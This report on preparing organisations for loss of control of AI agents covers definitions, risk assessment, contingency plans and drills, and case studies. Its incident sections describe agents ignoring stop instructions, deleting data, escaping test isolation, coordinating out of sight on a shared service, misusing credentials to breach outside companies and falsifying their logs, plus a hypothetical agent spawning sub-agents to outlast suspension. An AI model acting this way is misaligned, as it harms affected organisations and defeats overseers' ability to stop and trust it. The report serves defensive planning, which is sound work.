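# Planning for loss of control of AI systems: risk assessment, contingency plans and drills

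## What does losing control of an AI system mean, and who plans for it?

Loss of control of an AI system means that the people responsible for it cannot direct, stop or correct it in time to prevent serious harm. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about this in the early days of computing. It has become a practical concern for ordinary organisations with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as software, accounts or machines to carry out tasks over many steps.

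In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, although she had told it to confirm with her before acting. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox without problems. According to her explanation, relayed in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, the much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the record of its work once that record grows too long. The case falls short of the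 definition above because losing some emails is hardly serious harm, but it has the central feature of that definition, since the agent kept acting after the person in charge told it to stop.

Yue at least knew that her order had failed. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on defence in Eurasia Review, describes a worse hypothetical case. An operator of a military logistics system discovers unreliable data and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the suspension, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service until the deadline for safe cancellation has passed.

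### Competing definitions

"Loss of control" has no agreed definition. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events, called the term "poorly defined to date". Usage in older industries does little to settle the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that in aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path or a remote pilot who can no longer command a drone, and that in the nuclear sector it covers both a runaway chain reaction and a lost radioactive source. The definition matters for AI because lawmakers have begun to impose duties that refer to loss of control.

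The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide for developers of the most capable models, gives the broadest of the influential definitions. It defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". The definition requires no minimum level of harm and applies whether or not humans can regain control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, has a much narrower definition: AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. The report treats these as hypothesised scenarios and explicitly separates them from the unintended behaviour of today's systems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the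 research institution RAND, uses a definition that falls between the two. It requires that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, but sets no condition on how hard recovery must be.

An event from 2025 shows how much these definitions differ. Stix and colleagues describe an AI coding agent that wiped an entire production database (the live data a business runs on) despite explicit instructions to make no changes. They count this as loss of control under the Code, because nobody could reliably direct the agent, but not under the international report, because regaining control was simple. They used the report's 2025 wording, which required "no clear path to regaining control", but the event doesn't count under the 2026 wording either. Under the RAND definition, it depends on whether the loss of one database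 is potentially catastrophic, and for whom.

Their reading considers the Code's sentence in isolation, but the Code lists loss of control as a *systemic* risk, a legal category that requires a significant impact on the EU market. A developer could therefore fairly argue that one customer's lost database doesn't qualify. Regaining control of an agent also doesn't restore the data, so a company without a backup could switch the agent off easily and still have lost its database.

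Under the broad definition of loss of control, there are already incidents to study, while under the narrow one there are mostly laboratory experiments and forecasts. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system resist correction, such as strategic deception and copying itself to other machines, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. It is based on systems available up to mid-2025, which the reviewers consider a generation behind the frontier.

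Neither the Code's definition nor the international report's suits a hospital, a bank or a utility. The Code's wording, read literally, covers any agent that disregards an instruction, while the report's leaves out nearly everything that could go wrong inside one organisation. Such organisations need a definition that includes a time limit, which is why the one at the head of this section says "in time". The Eurasia Review article gives a similar definition for defence, under which accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope, within the time the mission requires. Nobody has to prove that the machine meant to defy anyone. The organisation has to notice the problem, decide what to do, intervene and confirm that the intervention worked, all within the time to harm, which is the time between the start of a failure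 and the first serious damage.

### Degrees of loss, and whose control it is

Stix and colleagues' answer to the muddle was to stop looking for a single definition and sort the scenarios that other writers had described. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or consensus definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to compare. They compared them by severity (how much harm a scenario does, and to how many people) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Persistence is about halting further damage. Repairing what has already happened is a separate matter. They then proposed three degrees, with borders based on estimated economic cost:

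  • Deviation: events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain.

  • Bounded loss of control: events that cause great damage or suffering and are difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.

  • Strict loss of control: events of maximal severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

The database deletion and the incident with Yue's inbox are both deviations. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the same work, describes the degrees as approximate terms and warns that confusing them leads people to overreact to minor failures and under-prepare for serious ones.

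That seems right, but the scale is designed for governments. An event counts as bounded loss of control rather than deviation only if it is of national importance, so a failure that killed several patients in one hospital could still be a "deviation". An organisation will need finer distinctions at the bottom of the scale, where almost all of its scenarios fall. At the top, the strict category ties permanence to extreme severity, but one can occur without the other. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the international report's definition for planning purposes and points out that even a permanent loss of control need not end in catastrophe.

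*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a different complaint, that people argue about losing control without first explaining what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense exists at several levels. A bank that cannot stop a misbehaving payments agent has lost control of the agent, but if its staff can process payments some other way, it still has control over payments, which it cares about more. One party can also lose control while another keeps it. The users of the coding agent in 2025 lost control of it for a while, but nothing in Stix and colleagues' account suggests that the developer of the underlying model lost the ability to change or withdraw that model.

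This accounts for some of the disagreement over definitions. Uuk and colleagues deliberately define loss of control from the developer's perspective, as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology, in a definition quoted in *Signals in the Noise*, focuses on the human operator, who loses control when they can no longer prevent undesired outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. An event can meet either definition without meeting the other.

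Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss by itself. This concept is so wide that almost any badly failed plan counts as a loss of control, and they accept that such losses have existed for a long time. The concept is more useful for asking whose control a plan concerns, and over what, than for classifying incidents.

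### Misuse, software faults and cyberattacks

In misuse, a person keeps control of the system and uses it to do harm. Misuse and loss of control overlap when somebody designs or instructs an AI system to undermine human control, a possibility that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers. Motives could include malice or a sincere belief that AI systems should be freer. Such an event would begin as misuse and could end with nobody in control, not even the person who started it.

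Loss of control is a state that an ordinary software fault may or may not cause. If a payroll program miscalculates and a clerk switches it off before payday, there was a fault but no loss of control. The Eurasia Review article distinguishes between an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention and a system that no one can bring back under control. Under the definition that includes a time limit, loss of control begins at the failed intervention, provided that serious harm follows.

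Stix and colleagues list "pure malfunctions" as a possible trigger for loss of control, alongside misalignment, which is a system's propensity to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, for example when many agents interact faster than people can oversee them, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. The difference matters for the response because an accidental process should stop once somebody cuts the link that drives it, while an adversarial system adapts to attempts to stop it.

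Misalignment also differs from loss of control. Uuk and colleagues argue that a perfectly aligned system will stay controllable, but that people may be able to control an unaligned one with enough safety measures. Planners can therefore work without first settling what goals a system has.

A cyberattack usually involves an outsider who breaks in. If the outsider hijacks a company's AI agent, the company has lost control of it, but the event does not meet the international report's definition because somebody still controls the agent. The distinction will matter little to the company's staff in the first hour, when they need to cut the agent's access whoever is steering it. An agent can also carry out an intrusion that nobody ordered. According to the Eurasia Review article, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation took unsanctioned actions on the live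 internet in 10 of 122 runs, and that one tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The evaluators had deliberately enabled internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off.

Control can also be lost more slowly, in a way the international report calls passive. People come to rely on AI systems so heavily for decisions or other important functions that they can no longer control them in practice. An organisation in this position may have a working off switch but depend on the system too much to use it.

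### From scenario to drill

Planning for these failures starts with a hazard, which is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. In the hypothetical logistics system, the hazard is an agent that can delegate work and has permission to redirect shipments (a permission is an authorisation that lets an AI system use a tool or resource). The planner then writes a scenario, which is a chain of events from a cause, through failed safeguards, to a consequence. A safeguard is any measure that prevents a failure, detects it or limits its harm. In the logistics scenario, the data become faulty, the operator uses the suspension control, the suspension does not reach the delegated agent, and supplies go to the wrong place.

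Consequence analysis comes next. The planner supposes that the scenario has happened, however improbable it seems, and works out what follows: who runs short, after how many hours, and whether anyone can still turn the lorries round. This gives the severity, persistence and time to harm. It is worth doing before anyone discusses probability, because people are unlikely to analyse a scenario they have dismissed as far-fetched.

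Likelihood is a separate judgement of how probable the scenario is over a stated period or number of uses. Stating the period or number is essential because a failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 uses will happen about once in two centuries if the system is used weekly, but about every ten days if it is used a thousand times a day.

Once both judgements are made, somebody has to decide whether to accept the risk, add safeguards, narrow the system's permissions or not use it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has developers follow much the same sequence. They identify risks and build scenarios, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, add mitigations and start the assessment again.

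Some risk will remain after that, and the contingency plan covers it. The plan sets out in advance the decisions, roles and actions for a specified failure. For the logistics system, it would name the person who may revoke the agents' access on both services. Revoking access is a form of containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading or doing further harm before its cause is removed. The plan might also include a circuit breaker, an automatic interruption, set in advance, that staff can reset once they understand the cause. This could be a cap on how many shipments can be rerouted in an hour. The plan would also describe the fallback, which is how essential work continues while the AI system is off. Here, clerks might do the work by telephone. Gruetzemacher advises containing the incident first, then eliminating the threat, and only then relaxing the containment, because lifting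 it early recreates the conditions in which the trouble began.

The last step is a drill, either a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions in a simulated incident, or a live test, in which they actually shut the system down. A drill for the logistics system would expose the gap before a real failure did if it checked the second service's records as well as the confirmation on the main screen. The planner would then need to write a new scenario covering that gap.

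### What developers, deployers and governments can each see and do

No single party can do all of this well. The developer, the organisation that builds an AI system, knows how it trained the model and how the model behaved in tests. It can retrain the model, restrict it or withdraw it from every customer at once, unless it has published the model for anyone to download. Others can then modify and run copies without the developer seeing. The developer also mostly cannot see what happens on a customer's premises. The Code reflects this division. It covers models and leaves out the AI systems that other companies build around them, although developers should take those systems into account as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Somani and colleagues want developers to establish escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

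By contrast, the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, will seldom know why a model did something, but it knows which accounts and machines the agent can reach, what depends on them and how long the work can wait. It also sets the permissions and runs the fallback. Stix and colleagues concentrate on these outside factors because, they argue, nobody yet understands well enough how a model's own capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. Their first recommendation on permissions is the old security rule of granting the minimum that the task requires, which a deployer can follow today without special knowledge of AI. A developer that runs its own agents in-house has both jobs.

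Governments have the least direct view of AI systems. Developers keep much of what they know about their models proprietary, as the international report notes, and detection still relies on developers' own testing and monitoring, with limited outside checks. But a government can gather reports from many organisations and notice what no single one would. It can also compel reporting, protect whistleblowers and coordinate with other countries. It may be the only party able to order measures that reach beyond one company, such as an emergency shutdown across a sector or the isolation of part of a national network, both of which Gruetzemacher lists as responses.

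The weak point is the handover between deployers, developers and governments. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found that developers' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Deployers therefore had no shared standard for when to alert a developer, nor did developers have one for when to contact a ministry.

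## What happened when operators lost control of automated systems?

Operators lost control of automated systems long before AI agents existed. Two of the older cases, a stockbroker's runaway trading program and the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, are useful to planners because government investigators studied what people had expected and how they reacted. The AI cases of 2026 are less clear, and much of what the public knows about them comes from the organisations involved.

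### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them, but it agreed to pay $12 million, according to an SEC press release (2013).

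Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. The eighth server could still run an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order happened to switch it on. A counter should have stopped the function once it had filled an order, but Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the function never stopped. The router generated over 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders.

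At about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight began e-mailing staff about the fault. It sent 97 messages before the opening, but nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. However, their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where each one came from.

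Staff then searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which revived the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response when a system misbehaves, but it depends on a correct diagnosis, and staff could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause. Knight had no procedure for an incident like this, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

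Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of a single trading group, triggered when losses passed a limit, but nothing comparable on the router. The year before, its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, which is where consequence analysis starts. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

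### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Nobody at Knight had written down what staff should do. Boeing's safety assessment, by contrast, relied on specific assumptions about how pilots would respond if the 737 MAX's flight-control software malfunctioned. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), can push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It activated when it should not have on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone aboard.

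Engineers examine such software in a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a system can fail and rates how dangerous each failure would be. The rating depends partly on the crew, because a failure is less dangerous if pilots quickly recognise and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both foreign investigations, examined this step in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It was concerned that the pilots had not responded as Boeing's assessment assumed they would. The NTSB traced Boeing's assumptions to guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

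The pilots had more to deal with than one misbehaving system. They "were faced with multiple alarms and alerts at the same time", as NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt put it in remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA's guidance did not adequately account for this, and the NTSB made seven recommendations to correct the assumptions and to help crews work out which warning matters most. (Alarm design comes up again in the section on what should set a plan in motion.)

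The NTSB stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions, so its findings don't show how well the crews flew. That hardly matters for risk assessment. When a safeguard depends on a person reacting, the assessor has to ask how ordinary people react in the conditions the failure creates, with several alarms going off and nothing to identify the cause.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

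In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

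The trouble had begun two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to get around its lack of internet access and failed. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a different file left a note for other agents in an internal software service they shared. On 26 May, agents reached the internet without permission for the first time and wrote a file to an outside platform using somebody else's credentials.

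One team at OpenAI saw the agents' messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and the next day responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were accessing the internet again.

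According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Responders had identified the message board only eight days before, but this knowledge didn't reach the people deciding whether to restart.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and some recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, said that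 the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including earlier steps through other parties' systems.

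Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in before OpenAI knew it had lost control of the agents responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify whose it was. It reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that the company's users rely on. Among other repairs, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so thin weekend cover was presumably part of the problem. Staff had also counted on using commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, and they had to switch to an openly available model on their own machines.

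OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised another alert, about agents attacking OpenAI's internal network. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents.

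Responders were slow compared with the agents on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in a company system and took full control of an underlying machine. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios wrote more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company "missed and failed to act on" them. Both descriptions are fair, but for different signals. The late-May observation got lost, but on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, somebody looked at the evidence and chose to let the run continue.

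### Cases found after OpenAI's disclosure

A public disclosure by OpenAI on 21 July led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet through another company's evaluation environment and then gained access to a real organisation's systems. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six affected ones.

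The earliest incident dated to April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cyber evaluations that day, had found all three incidents by 24 July and told the affected organisations on 27 July. Two of the three had not noticed the breaches, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The Claude models had wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation, whereas at least some of OpenAI's agents knew they were attacking a real company.

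The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident within days of OpenAI's announcement. During the evaluation described in the first section, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which dates the activity to 25–28 July and describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with no known harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents contacted real people with malicious files and left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Once it discovered the activity, AISI declared a security incident and contained it within roughly an hour.

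On 4 August, the day of AISI's announcement, a second testing organisation also reported cases from July. Some of the attempts across the two reports had succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### How long it took, and who noticed

The Hugging Face case has two rows below because OpenAI's loss of control over its agents began well before the attack. All dates except Knight's are in 2026.

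| Case | First faulty or unauthorised act | Who noticed, and when | Containment and notification | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Error messages from about 8:01 a.m.; runaway orders from the 9:30 a.m. opening | Senior staff, at the opening | Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes | Loss of over $460 million |
| OpenAI's agents inside OpenAI | 26 May (first successful unauthorised internet access) | An internal team in late May; a monitoring tool on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5–6 July and began stopping the runs on 19 July | Outage of an internal service; intruders in research systems |
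| OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face | 11 July (first entry to production systems) | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | Known activity ended on 13 July; OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Exposed credentials and private data; four copied code repositories |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July and informed the organisations on 27 July | Unauthorised access to three organisations' systems |
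| AISI's evaluation | 25 July | AISI, probably by 28 July | AISI contained the activity about an hour after discovery and announced it on 4 August | None known |

The delays, measured from the first unauthorised act, ranged from 45 minutes at Knight to between 12 and 16 weeks at Anthropic. OpenAI stopped the runs nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access, and took nine days to learn that its agents had entered Hugging Face. Knight had the shortest delay but by far the largest known financial loss, because its time to harm was a matter of minutes. Anthropic took months, but the reported damage was much smaller. Planners should therefore compare each delay with the time to harm in the same case. At Hugging Face, the agents spread widely in less than 13 hours, so even a response on the next working day would have been too late.

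The delay can also be split into the time before anyone noticed the problem and the time between noticing and acting. Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before anyone noticed. Nobody had searched the transcripts for this kind of behaviour, and once somebody did, the search took about a day. At OpenAI, people had seen important parts of the problem by late May and again on 27 June, and much of the delay came after that. More monitoring would have helped Anthropic a lot, but it would have done little for OpenAI unless the company also changed who heard about an alert and who could stop a run. OpenAI seems to agree, since its plan of action includes set triggers for escalation and clearer rights to pause or terminate activity.

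Outsiders played a large part in discovering both developers' incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, and Anthropic started looking only because of a competitor's announcement. But outsiders can't be relied on to notice. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents never did, and the agents' activity inside OpenAI was largely invisible from outside. At Knight and AISI, staff found the problems themselves.

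The assumption that a person will step in failed in several ways. Boeing's assessment relied on pilots recognising the malfunction. Knight had people watching the screens but had never told them when to shut the system down. At OpenAI on 27 June, trained responders were on duty, received the alert and traced it to the right run, but decided not to stop it. A plan that only named "the on-call engineer" as the safeguard would have seemed adequate that day, but it would not have prevented that decision.

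### What the record leaves out

All the AI cases in the table arose while developers or testers were training or evaluating models, often with safeguards removed. AISI's evaluation had safeguards removed, as did OpenAI's, in which the models ran without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI argues that those protections would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. That may be right, but OpenAI is judging its own product after the event.

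The tasks were also unusual, since few businesses give their software hundreds of hacking problems that may have no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

On the other hand, the attempt of 8 May began during a spreadsheet task with links that wouldn't open, and the first note to other agents was about a missing file. Both problems are common in office work, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole affair as something that happens only in hacking tests. The agents were still in training, though, so the episode doesn't show that a finished product would behave the same way.

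Nobody can count the incidents that went unnoticed, either. Anthropic's three would probably still be unknown if OpenAI had kept quiet. Anthropic found them because it had kept its transcripts and could search more than 140,000 of them. Many organisations that use agents will not be able to do this. The public record therefore overrepresents organisations that test heavily, keep logs and publish what they find, and an organisation with no known incidents may just not have looked. This makes it very hard to turn incident counts into probabilities, a problem discussed in the section on likelihood.

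Even the best-documented AI case rests on imperfect evidence. METR sent three investigators to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period they examined and could redact non-public information, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. The datasets missed a small fraction of the agents' activity, and the volume of material forced the investigators to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record of what they did.

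METR also acknowledged a conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with AI companies and knew that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators in. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to establish which safeguards were active, what in a model's training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation of that kind could take weeks or months.

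Such an inquiry would still focus on the model, but an organisation writing a contingency plan would probably learn more from the decision of 27 June. It would want to know what the on-call staff could see, whom they consulted, and whether they thought they had the authority to stop a run. The SEC's order gives this kind of detail about Knight, including what was missing from the monitoring screen. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside METR's scope, and OpenAI's technical report covers the decision in one sentence.

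## Which failures belong in the assessment, and how are they found?

Most organisations that use AI agents have no incident of their own to study. Their risk assessors therefore have to start from the system they plan to use and work out what it could do and what might keep people from stopping it.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues propose a screen that doesn't require understanding a model's inner workings. The assessor looks at the system's deployment context, affordances (what it could act on, or with) and permissions.

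The deployment context consists of an environment and a use case. Both matter, since an AI system that transcribes archive documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps to select targets. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects, and if the environment is so complex, and the time to respond so short, that one failure could quickly set off others. The main examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. Stix and colleagues would reject AI in a few contexts, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever its benefits.

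Affordances include an email account, internet access, and the ability to run code or give instructions to other AI systems. For each one, the assessor asks whether the task requires it, then lists every action it makes possible, including unintended ones. For example, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could give itself more computing power or wider access.

Permissions determine which of its possible actions a system is allowed to take. An agent might be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. Broad permissions also reduce oversight, because an agent allowed to run any code on a machine can act without its user knowing. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant them more permissions.

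Assessors should check that access controls, and not just instructions, enforce the limits on what an AI system may do. The coding agent that wiped a company's database in 2025 had been clearly told to change nothing, but it still had the access it needed to delete the data.

The screen needs repeating at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. Eurasia Review's article on defence lists events that should prompt a reassessment: a new model, an added tool, an expanded permission or a change in how agents delegate work.

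### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

The screen shows where harm could occur, but the assessor also needs to consider what might cause it. Gruetzemacher's accidental category covers failures that come from how people and AI systems interact. People may depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, or they may be unable to agree to switch it off. Agents may also compete for a shared resource, such as energy or the cash available in a financial market, and exhaust it before anyone can intervene. An adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it, and his example is a power-seeking agent that its developers failed to align.

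Gruetzemacher applies these categories only to catastrophes and accepts that they can overlap. They are still useful to a hospital or a bank, because they affect which safeguards an assessor can trust. In an accidental scenario, the assessor can usually assume that the agent's logs are honest and that it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Neither assumption is safe in an adversarial scenario. (The two types also call for different responses, which the section on contingency plans covers.)

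Real cases can be hard to classify. Some of OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their task at Hugging Face, but they seem to have done so mainly to learn how a test was scored. It is probably more practical to write the accidental version of a scenario first, then ask at each step what would change if the agent were working against the staff.

### Which scenarios are credible enough to include

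An assessor can imagine far more failures than anyone has time to analyse. The filters that Stix and colleagues used to sort published scenarios are a reasonable starting point for choosing among them. They counted a passage as a scenario only if it narrated in detail the events leading to the outcome, or argued in great detail how an AI system could cause it. They compared only scenarios that described the outcome well enough for them to estimate its economic cost. They designed these filters for a literature review, but an assessor can adapt them by requiring that somebody be able to write down each step from cause to consequence and say roughly who would be harmed.

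People inside an organisation can be stricter, because they know what access the system has. Every step of a candidate failure should be possible with that access, or with access the system could plausibly obtain. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) discarded a candidate in which data left a company as a side effect of an agent's work, because it was unrealistic under the controls they had assumed. They dropped another because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. An assessment that keeps cases of this second kind soon fills up with bugs that the IT department already handles.

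A scenario does not need a precedent to be included in the assessment. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that a failure has not happened. Low probability is not a reason to exclude a scenario at this stage either.

Assessors also should not leave out a scenario just because they are confident that someone would step in. Human intervention is a safeguard, and the scenario should include it as a step that can fail, as it did on the 737 MAX.

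### The hospital case

In an invented case, a hospital group uses an AI agent to order medicines for five hospitals and move stock between them. The agent delegates the transfers to a sub-agent, a second AI agent that it starts and instructs. A pharmacist notices that the agent is working from wrong stock figures and suspends it. The screen shows the agent as suspended, but the sub-agent has its own access to the stock system and keeps issuing transfers, so medicines continue to leave hospitals that need them. The military logistics example in Eurasia Review has the same central fault.

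Controlling medicine stock is a high-stakes context because some patients can't wait for a medicine, and a shortage in one hospital can spread as others try to cover it. A hurried assessor might still put it in a low-risk category because it sounds like clerical work. The agent's affordances are the suppliers' ordering systems, the stock system and the ability to start sub-agents. The last is the easiest to overlook because it has no obvious connection with medicines.

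The scenario is credible because every step uses access that the hospital group granted for routine work. As described, it is accidental. In an adversarial version, the agent might start the sub-agent because it expects the pharmacist to suspend it, but the pharmacist would see the same screen in both versions.

### The hospital case, step by step

Screening the agent's access would not have revealed that the suspension does not extend to the sub-agent. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such faults. The engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as designed. The standards body SAE International published a standard for STPA in 2025.

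The analyst first lists the losses, which are outcomes the people responsible consider unacceptable. For the hospital group, one is that a patient dies or is injured because a medicine is missing. Another is that the group can no longer account for its stock.

The next step is to identify hazards, such as a hospital holding less of an urgent medicine than its patients need, or an agent still being able to move stock after a pharmacist has withdrawn its authority. A sudden influx of patients would turn either hazard into a loss. "The AI malfunctions" would be a poor description of a hazard because it doesn't specify a state that anyone could prevent or check for.

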